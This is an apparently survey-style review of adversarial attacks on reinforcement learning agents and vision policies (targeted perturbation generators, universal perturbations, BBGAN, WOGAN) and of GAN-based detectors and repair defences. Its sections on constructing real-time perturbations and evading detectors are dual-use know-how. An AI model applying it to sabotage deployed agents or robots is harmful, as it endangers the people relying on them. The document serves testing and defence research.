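Li and colleagues ranked the attacks by a single score, using weights they chose themselves of 0.5 for the loss of return, 0.49 for the consistency ratio and 0.01 for image quality in decibels. Targeted PGN came first in every game, but they had already excluded untargeted PGN as too weak. In MsPacman, untargeted PGN lowered the return by only half a percent, yet by the same formula it would have scored about 0.65, ahead of targeted PGN's 0.61.

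The image-quality figures are also puzzling. Targeted PGN scored 15.9 decibels in Pong, which implies a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel if brightness runs from 0 to 1. That change is easy to see and far exceeds the stated limit of 0.1 on the norm of the whole perturbation.

The evidence that PGN is fast is stronger. Once trained, the autoencoder version took about a thousandth as long as the Carlini–Wagner attack and was faster than PGD and the fast gradient sign method. Training it requires only recordings of the victim's play and white-box access to the victim's network. The attacker doesn't need to know the reward, because a DQN's values estimate it.

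### One perturbation for every screen

An attacker who mainly wants speed can do without the generator as well. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed a single perturbation in advance, called a universal perturbation, and added it to every observation.

The attacker copies the victim's network and records one episode of its play, keeping only the screens on which the choice of action matters most. The algorithm starts with a blank perturbation and goes through these screens one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the victim's action, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would change it, adds it and trims the total to the permitted size. It stops when the perturbation changes the action on 95% of the screens or when it reaches a maximum number of passes.

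For a DQN playing Pong, computing the universal perturbation in advance took about 36 seconds. Adding it to a screen then took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for the fast gradient sign method. Both fit within the roughly 16 milliseconds between frames, so the extra speed matters less than it may seem. With a budget of 0.01 per pixel, the universal perturbation reduced the victim's score from 21 to −21. A stricter version, which uses the same pattern for all four screens in an observation, reduced the score to −19.8.

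The stricter version, a universal perturbation, has the practical advantage that it can be added to each new screen as it arrives. A Pong observation contains four screens, three of which the agent has already stored, so an attack that makes new changes to all four at each step has to rewrite the agent's memory. Tekgul and colleagues raise this objection to the fast gradient sign method, but it applies equally to Tretschk and colleagues' generator.

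Tekgul and colleagues also attacked an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty to resist changes of up to 1/255. The agent still scored 21 at a budget of 0.01. At 0.02, the universal perturbations and most of the other attacks made it lose almost every point.

Their own defence monitors the agent's actions rather than the screens. It learns from normal games how often each action follows another, and raises an alarm when those frequencies change. In Pong, it caught all five attacks they tried without a false alarm, which supports Li and colleagues' view that behaviour reveals an attack. It did less well in Breakout, where an attacked game often ends before enough actions have accumulated.

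*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three white-box attacks on the camera images of a surgical robot in a laboratory: a universal perturbation, a repeated gradient attack and a generator without a discriminator. The robot's policies had learned by imitating a human operator, not by reinforcement learning. One task was to pick up pieces of foam that stood in for dead tissue. Without an attack, the three policies succeeded in 70–90% of trials.

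The gradient attack and the generator both reduced success to zero, while two of the policies still succeeded in at least half of their ten trials under the universal perturbation. The gradient attack took between 84 milliseconds and 4.6 seconds per image, which is too slow for many robots, and the generator took 4–8 milliseconds. But the generator's images had a structural similarity to the originals of only 0.68–0.81, compared with at least 0.94 for the other two attacks. Jin and colleagues had replaced the strict cap on pixel changes with a penalty that favours changes resembling different lighting. Their generator could therefore make larger changes, so its success can't be attributed to its design alone.

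### Learning from records of other attacks

The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), the 2026 method that outperformed advRL-GAN in most black-box tests, also works without a discriminator. He et al. trained it on 40,000 recorded episodes in which one of five simpler methods, including the fast gradient sign method and random noise, was used to attack an agent.

From these records, two networks estimate the advantage A of each perturbation, meaning how much more harm it did than would be usual in the same situation. He and colleagues then limit extreme estimates with the formula

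A / (1 + λ|A|)

With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 100 becomes 0.99, so a single perturbation whose advantage is greatly overestimated cannot dominate training. A transformer learns to produce perturbations from the recent screens, actions and perturbations, together with a target advantage. It uses histories of 5, 10 and 20 steps at once. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage achievable in the current state, and the transformer produces a perturbation meant to achieve it. A penalty on the perturbation's norm keeps the changes small.

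Against A3C agents in the black-box setting, the attack reduced the return to 20.4 in Breakout and −18.5 in Pong, while advRL-GAN reduced it to 45.3 and −11.4. The attack was also about nine times as fast in Pong, at 1.56 milliseconds per screen. advRL-GAN matched it only against the TRPO agent in Pong.

The method's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. The 40,000 episodes contain far more than the 800,000 steps on which Yu and Sun trained advRL-GAN, since that total would allow only 20 steps per episode and a game of Pong lasts far longer. In the black-box setting, the attacker collects the records from substitute agents instead of the victim, but still needs access to the victim's environment. The records must also contain attacks that worked. In the game Seaquest, a DQN scored about 2,385 without an attack. An attack trained on episodes in which the fast gradient sign method had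 removed more than 80% of the return lowered the score to 360, while one trained on random perturbations lowered it only to 2,326.

He and colleagues' detection tests give the most direct evidence on whether a discriminator helps. If training against one made altered screens harder to tell from real ones, detectors should have caught fewer of advRL-GAN's screens than of those from the newer attack, which was trained without one. In Pong, the two detectors flagged 45% and 35% of the newer attack's screens, within two percentage points of their rates for advRL-GAN. In Seaquest, the first detector caught 65% of advRL-GAN's screens and 43% of the newer attack's. In Qbert, it caught 56% of advRL-GAN's and 47% of the newer attack's.

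## Can a GAN find whole environments in which an agent fails?

A policy can fail even when nobody has tampered with its observations, for example because a camera sits slightly too low or a race track bends too sharply. To find such failures, a tester changes a simulator's settings before an episode begins. The simulator then produces observations as usual, so nobody has to intercept the agent's input. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) argue in *SADA* that changes in viewpoint, lighting or street layout are more likely to arise in practice than pixel-level perturbations.

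The search space is also much smaller than for pixel changes, because a few numbers can describe the weather, the camera position or the layout of a track. A small GAN can generate these numbers, and the simulator can render the images from them.

### How BBGAN learns from failures

Hamdi and colleagues call their method BBGAN, short for black-box GAN, because it uses only the agent's score. Let μ be a list of settings, E_μ the environment they define, and Q(A, E_μ) the score of agent A in that environment. The agent fails if its score is at or below a threshold ε. The fooling distribution P_μ′ covers all the settings in which it fails:

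μ′ ~ P_μ′ ⇔ Q(A, E_μ′) ≤ ε

This definition determines which settings belong to the distribution, but not how often each should appear.

At the start there are no samples from this distribution, so BBGAN has to collect some:

1. Draw N settings at random from the permitted ranges.
2. Run the agent in each environment and record its score.
3. Keep the s failing settings with the lowest scores. These form the induced set.
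4. Train an ordinary GAN, using the induced set as the real data.

Neither the generator nor the discriminator receives the agent's score. Information about failure enters only through the choice of the induced set.

To test the generator, Hamdi and colleagues draw M new settings from it and run the agent in each. The attack fooling rate is the share of these settings in which the agent fails.

In an invented example, a tester tries 1,000 combinations of camera tilt and rainfall in a driving simulator. The car fails in 80 of them, 60 because the camera points too far down and 20 because the rain is heavy. The tester keeps the 50 lowest-scoring combinations, which all happen to be camera failures. A GAN trained on them produces 100 new combinations, and the car fails in 90, so the attack fooling rate is 90%, compared with 8% for random settings. But the training data contains no rain failures,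 so the generator will probably not produce one, and the tester can't tell this from the fooling rate.

Hamdi and colleagues also tried a version with "boosting", in which they ran the agent in some of the generated environments, added the results to the original pool, selected a new induced set and trained another GAN on it.

### Object detection, driving and drone racing

They tested BBGAN on three systems:

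- **Object detection.** The YOLOv3 detector had to recognise an object in a computer-generated street scene. Eight settings controlled the camera, the light and the object's colour. The detector failed if its confidence in the correct class was 0.3 or lower.
- **Driving.** A car in the CARLA simulator drove straight, took one turn or navigated between two points. The settings were the camera's height, its tilt and the weather. The car failed if it completed no more than three of five routes.
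- **Drone racing.** A drone flew through the gates of a track whose shape depended on three, four or five control points. It failed if it passed no more than 70% of the gates.

Hamdi and colleagues always used an induced set of 100 settings. They selected these from 20,000 images for each of 12 object classes, but from only 1,000 samples for each driving or racing task. Each driving sample took 15 minutes, so running 1,000 one after another would take more than ten days.

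The experiments compared BBGAN with random settings and several other methods. The strongest competitor in driving and racing was Gaussian process regression, which predicts the score of an untried setting from the scores of similar ones. The testers trained it on all the samples, then used the settings with the lowest predicted scores.

The table gives the attack fooling rate, with the spread of the generated settings in brackets. The spread is the standard deviation of each setting on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged across settings. It should be about 0.58 for uniform random settings, and it is 0 for a generator that always produces the same environment.

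| Test | Random | Gaussian process | BBGAN | BBGAN with boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 45.7% (0.58) | 45.3% (0.49) | 74.5% (0.12) | 80.5% (0.10) |
| Driving straight | 8% (0.19) | 100% (0.01) | 100% (0.05) | 100% (0.01) |
| One turn | 18% (0.62) | 100% (0.27) | 98% (0.10) | 100% (0.001) |
| Navigation | 48% (0.57) | 100% (0.70) | 98% (0.14) | 100% (0.06) |
| Track, 3 points | 22% (0.60) | 74% (0.49) | 42% (0.16) | 86% (0.08) |
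| Track, 4 points | 30% (0.55) | 94% (0.49) | 94% (0.13) | 98% (0.03) |
| Track, 5 points | 16% (0.55) | 44% (0.49) | 86% (0.20) | 92% (0.003) |

BBGAN clearly outperformed the other methods on the most complex race track and in object detection, where the next best method, Bayesian optimisation, reached 56.1%. In driving, which had only three settings, it did no better than the Gaussian process. On the simplest track it did worse until boosting was added, which required extra runs of the agent that most other methods did not get.

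Small percentage differences mean little here because each driving or racing task had only 100 test samples according to the main text, or 50 according to the supplement. The gap between 98% and 100% is therefore one or two episodes.

### One failure, many times over

BBGAN's small spreads are a bigger problem than its fooling rates. It was meant to learn the whole fooling distribution, but with boosting its spread fell to 0.001 in the one-turn task and 0.003 on the five-point track. These generators had found one environment in which the agent fails and kept producing it, which is called mode collapse.

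On the one-turn task, the Gaussian process also reached a 100% fooling rate, with a spread of 0.27, so the BBGAN's narrow spread there cannot be due to the agent failing only in a narrow range of environments. On the four-point track, the Gaussian process matched the basic BBGAN's fooling rate with more than three times the spread.

Hamdi and colleagues checked for mode collapse. One check was that the standard deviation was not zero, but a standard deviation of 0.001 passes that check. They also compared some generated scenes with their nearest neighbours in the induced set and found that the generated scenes were new. This rules out copying but not mode collapse, because a generator can produce many new settings that are all close together.

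Their choice of induced set probably contributed. For navigation, 46.3% of the 1,000 samples were failures, so keeping only the 100 lowest-scoring samples left out more than three quarters of the failures already found. For bicycles, the induced set contained about 3% of the failures. Their argument that BBGAN learns the full distribution requires the induced set to grow without limit, but it stayed at 100 in the experiments. Boosting may have narrowed the set further, because they repeated each newly scored sample five times to save computation. An induced set of 100 could then contain as few as 20 different settings.

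The failures showed that the driving policy was sensitive to small changes in the camera's height and tilt but hardly affected by the weather, and that the drone had trouble with sharp turns. A tester could probably have learned the same from the scored random samples, without a GAN.

Some failures also depended on details of the simulation. Camera and lighting settings learned on a simple model of a car caused the detector to fail 96.4% of the time on that model. On a more detailed car, they never caused a failure, while random settings did so 26% of the time. Transfer in the opposite direction was much better. In photographs of a toy motorbike, the learned settings caused failures 21% of the time, compared with 4.3% for random viewpoints.

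None of the three victims appears to have been trained with reinforcement learning. YOLOv3 is an object detector trained on labelled images, and it takes no actions. The driving policy learned by imitation. The drone used a neural network to choose waypoints from images and a conventional controller to follow them, and the original work describes training the network by regression, a form of supervised learning. BBGAN needs only a score, so it could be applied to a reinforcement learning agent without modification, but these experiments do not show how well it would work on one.

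### Searching and training in turn

BBGAN can learn only from the failures in its pool, and that pool comes entirely from random sampling unless boosting is used. WOGAN instead alternates between searching and training. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) introduced it in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* and used it to find roads on which a simulated car leaves its lane.

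WOGAN starts with 60 random roads and measures how far the car strays from its lane on each. One network, the analyser, learns to predict this distance for new roads, while a Wasserstein GAN learns to generate roads like those where the car has strayed farthest. The generator proposes roads until the analyser predicts that the car will stray far enough on one of them. The simulator runs that road, the result joins the training data, and the cycle repeats. A road on which the car goes halfway out of its lane can help the generator find one on which it goes all the way out.

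In two hours of testing, WOGAN found an average of 31.3 failing roads, compared with 21.5 for a genetic algorithm and 8.7 for random search. Its failing roads were less varied, with a diversity of 11.5 compared with 16.9 and 16.4. (The genetic algorithm's roads had more points, which made them more varied to begin with.)

Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, gave the method a stricter goal than BBGAN's, which was that the generator should sample all failing tests equally often. They point out that a generator that kept producing a single failing test would otherwise look successful. They trained WOGAN on 300 roads, generated 300 new ones with it and grouped similar failures. At three settings of road complexity, WOGAN found an average of 7.7, 5.8 and 14.3 groups of failures, compared with 5.3, 3.8 and 7.0 for 300 random roads. WOGAN therefore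 found more kinds of failure, but the comparison does not count the 300 runs needed to train it.

Much of the improvement over random roads may come from the analyser. In a simplified driving simulator, Peltomäki and Porres measured how close each road came to causing a failure, on a scale where 0 is a failure. For roads of medium complexity, the quarter of random roads closest to failure scored 0.317 or less. The generator alone lowered this figure to 0.285, and the generator and analyser together lowered it to 0.184.

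WOGAN also performed poorly when failures were very rare. In a test of a fighter jet's system for avoiding the ground, random sampling found a failure in three of 50 runs, and the trained generators found none. The simulator's own software drove the car in the road tests, so these results do not come from reinforcement learning agents either.

### Searching without a GAN

The most direct evidence on reinforcement learning agents comes from methods that search for failures without a GAN. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) starts from environments in which the agent failed during training and uses a genetic algorithm to evolve new ones. A surrogate model predicts whether the agent will fail, so the agent doesn't have to be run in every candidate environment.

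In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the surrogate with a world model, a network that learns from the training log how the environment and the agent behave. The model predicts several episodes in a new environment and estimates how likely the agent is to fail. They tested the method on agents trained by reinforcement learning to park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright and drive on a track. Out of 50 environments run in the simulator, the best versions found on average 14.5 new failures for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for driving. Random search found 0.5 on the parking task.

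At that rate, 1,000 random parking environments would contain only about ten failures, far too few for BBGAN's induced set of 100. The agents that Hamdi and colleagues attacked failed in at least 8% of random environments, so their experiments did not face the shortage of failures that a well-trained agent would create.

Replaying a list of known failures finds no new ones. The list also goes out of date, because the agent continues to learn after a failure is recorded. When Xu and colleagues reran the parking environments with the finished agent, it succeeded in 71 of the roughly 118 where a failure had been recorded. A GAN trained on the old list would learn to produce many environments that the agent can now handle.

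Searches that start from a list can also get stuck. On the driving task, a genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures already in the log. Ranking newly sampled environments worked much better on this task.

Unlike a list, a trained generator can produce new failures on demand with little computation, and Peltomäki and Porres suggest retraining it when the system changes. But no study appears to have compared BBGAN or WOGAN with DreamTest on the same reinforcement learning agent, so it is unclear whether a GAN would find more failures for the same number of simulator runs.

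Newer generative models may cover failures more evenly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that make a car crash. Up to 21.34% of its samples led to a collision. In three of four traffic scenarios, the diffusion model's samples matched the range of known failures better than those from the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the worst cases found so far.

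Better coverage would still not explain why the agent fails. *SPHINX* (2026) argues that a generator guided only by outcomes cannot distinguish between scenarios that cause the same loss for different reasons. For example, a crash because the car failed to detect a pedestrian and a crash because it braked too late may produce the same loss.

### Training the controller at the same time

All of these methods leave the agent unchanged. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a scenario generator and a controller against each other. Their attacker network makes the environment difficult, and their defender network controls the system. Both networks share an objective J, the total margin by which the system meets its safety requirements:

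min over θ_A, max over θ_D of J(s₀, θ_A, θ_D)

Here s₀ is the starting state, and θ_A and θ_D are the weights of the attacker and the defender. The structure resembles a GAN's, but neither network classifies scenarios as real or generated. Limits on quantities such as friction and acceleration keep the scenarios physically possible. Unlike BBGAN, which fixes its settings before an episode, the attacker reacts to the system at every step.

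In one test, the defender balanced a pole on a moving cart while the attacker changed the friction and moved the target the cart had to follow. The defender met its safety requirements from all 1,000 random starting states, whereas a conventional controller failed from a few. In another test, the attacker drove the leading car in a convoy, braking and accelerating suddenly, while the defender drove the car behind. The defender generally kept a much larger safety margin than a conventional controller.

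The defender had an advantage in these comparisons because it had trained against the attacker it faced in the test. Bortolussi and colleagues also tried scenarios in which the environment did not react to the controller. In one such example, a convoy, both controllers stayed safe, but the defender drove less efficiently. They do not report training a new attacker against the finished defender, which would show whether the defender had become safer in general or had only learned to handle one attacker.

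## How can a GAN be turned into a detector of abnormal inputs?

A GAN trained on recordings of normal operation can score a new observation either by the discriminator's output or by how well the generator can reproduce the observation. If the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Most of these designs come from medical imaging, industrial monitoring and image classification, and were not tested on reinforcement learning agents.

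### Using the discriminator's output

The simplest method is to train a GAN on normal observations, discard the generator, and use D(x), the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real, as the score. A low score triggers an alarm. Scoring an observation takes one forward pass, which is fast enough for almost any agent.

In theory, a GAN's discriminator should not detect abnormal inputs well. With a perfect generator, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every normal screen, and training does not determine its output for a tampered screen that resembles neither the normal screens nor the generated ones. Improving the generator can therefore make the detector worse.

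Real training does not reach this ideal, so the discriminator usually keeps some useful information. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2017) describes a GAN trained on scans of healthy retinas and used to look for fluid in other scans. The discriminator's output alone reached an AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. At the chosen cut-off, it caught 51% of the abnormal images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the normal ones.

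### Rebuilding the observation

Schlegl and colleagues did better with the generator. Their method, AnoGAN, assumes that a generator trained only on normal data can reproduce a normal image but not an abnormal one. To score an image x, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random latent code z and generate the image G(z).
2. Measure how far G(z) is from x.
3. Follow the gradient back through the generator to find a better z, keeping the network's weights fixed.
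4. Repeat for 500 steps and use the remaining mismatch as the score.

The score is

A(x) = (1 − λ) · Σ|x − G(z)| + λ · Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|

The first sum adds up the pixel differences. The second compares the features f that an inner layer of the discriminator computes from each image, and does not use the discriminator's real-or-fake output. Schlegl and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

AnoGAN was trained on a million small patches from 270 healthy scans and reached an AUC of 0.89 on 8,192 patches from 20 other cases. A variant that used the discriminator's output instead of its features reached 0.88, so most of the improvement came from the pixel differences.

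Fluid in a retina changes an image far more than most attacks change an agent's input. Suppose a generator reproduces normal Pong screens with an average error of 0.01 per pixel value. A perturbation of 0.001 per value, enough to ruin many of the agents that Huang and colleagues attacked, can change the smallest achievable pixel error by at most 10%. The average change that advRL-GAN made in Pong, 0.000155, can change it by less than 2%. Ordinary variation between normal screens could easily hide such a difference. Pixel error would reveal small perturbations only if the generator reproduced normal screens very precisely.

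AnoGAN's search is also slow. In *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018) found that it took more than ten seconds to process a batch of 32 small colour images. Even with tabular data and much smaller networks, a batch took over a second. Both times are too long for an agent that acts ten times a second.

A learned encoder E replaces the search with a single pass that maps an observation to a latent code. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) describes f-AnoGAN, a 2019 successor to AnoGAN that first trains a GAN on normal images and then trains an encoder for it. Zenati and colleagues' method, ALAD, trains the encoder together with the GAN and uses three discriminators. The first checks whether images and codes belong together. The second checks whether converting an image to a code and back recovers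 the image, and the third checks whether converting a code to an image and back recovers the code.

The image-checking discriminator, D_xx, receives either two copies of an image or an image and its reconstruction, and learns to tell the two cases apart. ALAD's score compares the features that D_xx computes in these two cases:

A(x) = ‖f_xx(x, x) − f_xx(x, G(E(x)))‖₁

ALAD needed about 10 milliseconds per batch of images, roughly a thousandth of AnoGAN's time. Zenati and colleagues also tried using D_xx's final output as the anomaly score. That score did no better than chance on photographs of house numbers (AUC 0.50) and barely better on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles (0.54). This fits their argument that a discriminator becomes uninformative once the reconstructions are good.

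ALAD's own results on images were also weak. Zenati and colleagues treated one class as normal and the other nine as abnormal, and the AUC averaged 0.58 on house numbers and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Plain pixel distance did about as well as the discriminator's features. The model failed partly because it also reconstructed abnormal images. After training on the digit 3 alone, it could reproduce 2s and 5s fairly well because they look similar. A Pong screen with the ball in the wrong place might cause the same problem, since the generator has seen many screens with the ball somewhere else.

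### Sensor readings over time

Sensor readings that look normal individually can form an abnormal sequence. A running pump and a constant tank level may each be common, for example, but the combination is suspicious if it lasts two minutes. *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes GAN-AD, which was built for a water-treatment test plant and scores short windows of sensor data. Its generator and discriminator are both LSTMs, neural networks that retain information from earlier in a sequence.

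The plant recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second. Li, Chen and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of two minutes, kept one value for every ten seconds and compressed the 51 variables into five combinations that retained most of the variation. As in AnoGAN, a search finds the latent code whose generated window best matches the real one. The score is

S = λ · Res + (1 − λ) · D(x)

where Res is the sum of the remaining differences.

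As printed, the two parts of this score move in opposite directions for an abnormal window. The residual should be large, but D(x) should be low, because the discriminator gives high values to data that looks real. With equal weights, a normal window with a residual of 0.2 and D = 0.9 scores 0.55, and so does an abnormal one with a residual of 0.8 and D = 0.3. Replacing D(x) with 1 − D(x) would fix this. The formula is presumably a misprint, since the detector worked.

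Li, Chen and colleagues trained GAN-AD on seven days of normal operation and tested it on four days that included 36 attacks. It caught 64% of the abnormal data with a false-alarm rate of 0.46%, and 93% of its alarms were correct. A standard statistical method using the same five combinations caught 22% and had a false-alarm rate of 8.9%. GAN-AD caught at most 17% on single sensors, so most of the information seems to have been in the relations between sensors.

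A two-minute window suits a water tank better than an agent that acts quickly. If the detector waits for a complete new window before scoring it, an agent that acts every second could act on tampered readings about 120 times before the alarm.

### Producing artificial outliers

A different design uses the generator to produce examples of abnormal data. The idea is older than GANs: scatter artificial points at random over the whole space of possible inputs, and train a classifier to separate them from the real data. If the artificial points have a constant density u, the best classifier outputs

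p(x) / (p(x) + u)

where p(x) is the density of the real data. With u = 0.1, a common observation with density 0.3 gets 0.75 and a rare one with density 0.0003 gets 0.003. Because the second density is constant, the score now measures how common an observation is, which the discriminator of a fully trained GAN does not do.

Random points in a large observation space are rarely useful for training a classifier. A random Pong observation looks like television static, which a classifier can separate from real screens without learning anything about the faint marks that an attack adds.

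*Generative Adversarial Active Learning for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a GAN's generator to place the artificial points. In its method, SO-GAAL, the generated points start out scattered and move towards the real data during training. This forces the discriminator to draw an ever tighter boundary around the real data. The outlier score is 1 − D(x).

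Training has to stop at the right moment. In a two-dimensional example, SO-GAAL ranked the outliers perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell sharply as the game between the two networks approached equilibrium. By then the generator had concentrated its points in part of the real data, a case of mode collapse. As a result, some normal points had more artificial points around them than the outliers did, so they looked more abnormal. Without labelled outliers, the user has no direct way to tell when to stop.

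MO-GAAL uses several generators, ten in the experiments, to reduce this problem. It sorts the real data by the discriminator's output, divides them into ten equal groups and assigns one generator to each. Each generator aims for the lowest discriminator output in its group instead of an output of 1. MO-GAAL also places more artificial points around the sparser groups, because copying the whole data distribution exactly would again make the discriminator output 0.5 everywhere. After the generators stop training, the discriminator continues alone.

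MO-GAAL had the highest AUC on six of 14 real data sets. All 14 were tables with 8 to 5,408 columns, such as medical measurements, and none contained game screens. Liu and colleagues looked for outliers within the training data, whereas an agent's detector has to judge observations that arrive later. Those observations may be far from both the recorded data and the artificial points, where the discriminator's output is again unconstrained.

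### Checking an input against the decision it would cause

An attack on a classifier creates a mismatch between the image and the label. Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 6 so slightly that it still looks like a 6, but the classifier labels it a 7. The image is very unusual for a 7, but it is a plausible digit, so a detector that checks only whether it looks normal may let it through.

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, built a detector around this mismatch. They used an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose generator produces an image of a requested class and whose discriminator outputs both the probability that an image is real and a probability for each class. If the classifier under protection assigns image x to class ĉ, the detector can compute three numbers:

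- D(x), the probability that the image is real;
- p_D(ĉ|x), the discriminator's own probability for the class that the classifier chose;
- min over z of ‖x − G(z|ĉ)‖², the error of the best reconstruction as a member of that class.

For the altered 6, the generator has to draw a 7, so the reconstruction error should be large. The discriminator should also give the class "7" a low probability. A version that uses only the discriminator adds the logarithms of its two outputs:

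S_d = log D(x) + log p_D(ĉ|x)

and raises an alarm when S_d is too low.

Wang and colleagues compared the detectors at false-alarm rates of up to 20%. On their measure, a perfect detector scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02. The table gives results against a strong Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN, which ignores the class | 0.098 | 0.058 |
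| Reconstruction error for the predicted class | 0.153 | 0.018 |
| Discriminator score S_d | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| All three numbers combined | 0.192 | 0.180 |
| Best method without a GAN | 0.189 | 0.159 |

Checking the class clearly helped the discriminator. Reconstruction worked on digits but did no better than chance on CIFAR-10, where the generator reproduced even clean images badly. Reconstruction also took around 300 search steps per digit, while S_d took one forward pass.

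S_d can succeed despite the theoretical case against discriminators because its second term comes from ordinary classification. The discriminator learns from labelled images what a 7 looks like, and this remains useful when it can no longer tell real images from generated ones. A separately trained classifier might therefore provide much of the same protection without a GAN.

These results assume that the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew and optimised against both. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, every image fooled the classifier and passed the detector, although this took larger changes and more steps than fooling the classifier alone.

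For a reinforcement learning agent, the chosen action can replace the predicted class. The tester records normal play, labels each observation with the policy's action and trains the class-conditional GAN on the pairs. If the agent chooses to move down, for example, the detector checks whether the screen looks like those on which it normally does so.

However, an action is a less reliable label than a digit. When the ball is far away, the agent may move up or down on nearly identical screens, and some of Pong's actions are interchangeable. The discriminator would then give a low probability to many harmless actions and cause false alarms. Grouping equivalent actions or ignoring steps where the choice hardly matters would help. Robots with continuous actions, such as the force at a joint, would need a different model because there are no classes to compare.

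### Scoring and thresholding a Pong screen

An invented example shows how such a detector would run. The tester first lets the agent play 1,000 normal steps that were not part of the GAN's training data and computes S_d for each. Ten of the scores lie below −3.0. Setting the threshold at −3.0 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on these steps. (With far fewer steps, the estimate would be unreliable.)

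Now a clean screen arrives with the ball dropping, and the policy chooses "down". The discriminator outputs D(x) = 0.6 and gives "down" a probability of 0.9. The score is

log 0.6 + log 0.9 = −0.51 − 0.11 = −0.62

which is above the threshold, so the paddle moves down.

On the next screen, an attacker adds a perturbation that makes the policy choose "up". The screen still looks almost normal, so D(x) falls only to 0.5. But the discriminator gives "up" a probability of just 0.04:

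log 0.5 + log 0.04 = −0.69 − 3.22 = −3.91

This is below −3.0 and triggers an alarm. D(x) alone would hardly have distinguished the two screens.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that acts ten times a second, because it produces a false alarm about every ten seconds. If an attacker tampers with one step in 1,000 and the detector catches 90% of those steps, only about 8% of all alarms are real. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm.

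### After the alarm

When the detector flags an observation, the system can stop, hand control to something simpler or try to repair the observation. Wang and colleagues suggest answering "don't know" for flagged images or making a separate, more robust decision. Stopping is reasonable for a robot arm in a factory but may be dangerous for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway. If the system stops when an alarm is raised, an attacker could also disable it just by causing repeated alarms.

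A simpler controller avoids some of this danger, but it must not rely on the tampered observation, or the attack may mislead it too. For example, a car might slow down using radar when the detector flags its camera image. An agent with a single source of observations has no such fallback.

Repair replaces the suspicious observation with a cleaned version and lets the original policy continue. The best-known GAN method for this, Defense-GAN, was designed for image classifiers. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on clean images and searched for the latent code that minimises

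‖G(z) − x‖²

much as AnoGAN does. They took a fixed number of gradient steps from several random starting points. But where AnoGAN uses the remaining error as a score, Defense-GAN passes the reconstruction G(z) to the classifier in place of x. It does this for every image, so it needs no detector.

This approach assumes that a generator trained only on clean images cannot reproduce the perturbation but can reproduce everything else. In Pong, a reconstruction could match the background, the score and both paddles but omit the ball. The pixel error would be tiny, but the policy would lack the most important object on the screen.

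When Wang and colleagues' detector caught attacked digits, repair with Defense-GAN recovered the correct label in 92–93% of cases, slightly more than their own discriminator did. On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN recovered only 21%, compared with 82–83% for the discriminator. Repair with pix2pix, a different image-generation model, recovered at least 85%, so the low figure reflects a weakness of Defense-GAN's generator more than of image repair in general.

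Samangouei and colleagues expected the search to make Defense-GAN hard to attack with gradients. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a later method broke the defence by searching for worst-case changes among the images a generative model can produce. *Defense-GAN*'s early results are therefore mainly of historical interest. Adversarial examples that come from a generative model may also get through, according to *Generative Models for Security* (2021), because they contain no separate perturbation to remove. Zhao and colleagues' altered 3 is one such example, since it is a plausible image in its own right.

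RL-VAEGAN, which Hu and Sun proposed in 2021, adapts GAN-based repair to reinforcement learning agents. It combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a range of likely codes instead of a single one. The model treats a perturbation as a style laid over a screen's content. It maps clean and perturbed screens into a shared latent space for content, then redraws the content in the clean style for the policy. This avoids Defense-GAN's search, but the model has to learn from perturbed screens as well as clean ones, and it might not remove a perturbation with an unfamiliar style.

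### Detecting and denoising without a GAN

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) combines a detector of attacked observations with a denoiser that repairs them, and tests both on reinforcement learning agents. The method uses two variational autoencoders with a memory for earlier observations, rather than a generator trained against a discriminator.

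The first autoencoder, the detector, learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. It raises an alarm if any number in the current observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. Because the test uses the largest difference instead of the sum, one badly wrong sensor can trigger the alarm even when hundreds of others are accurate. After an alarm, the second autoencoder, the denoiser, estimates what the observation should have been, and the policy acts on this estimate.

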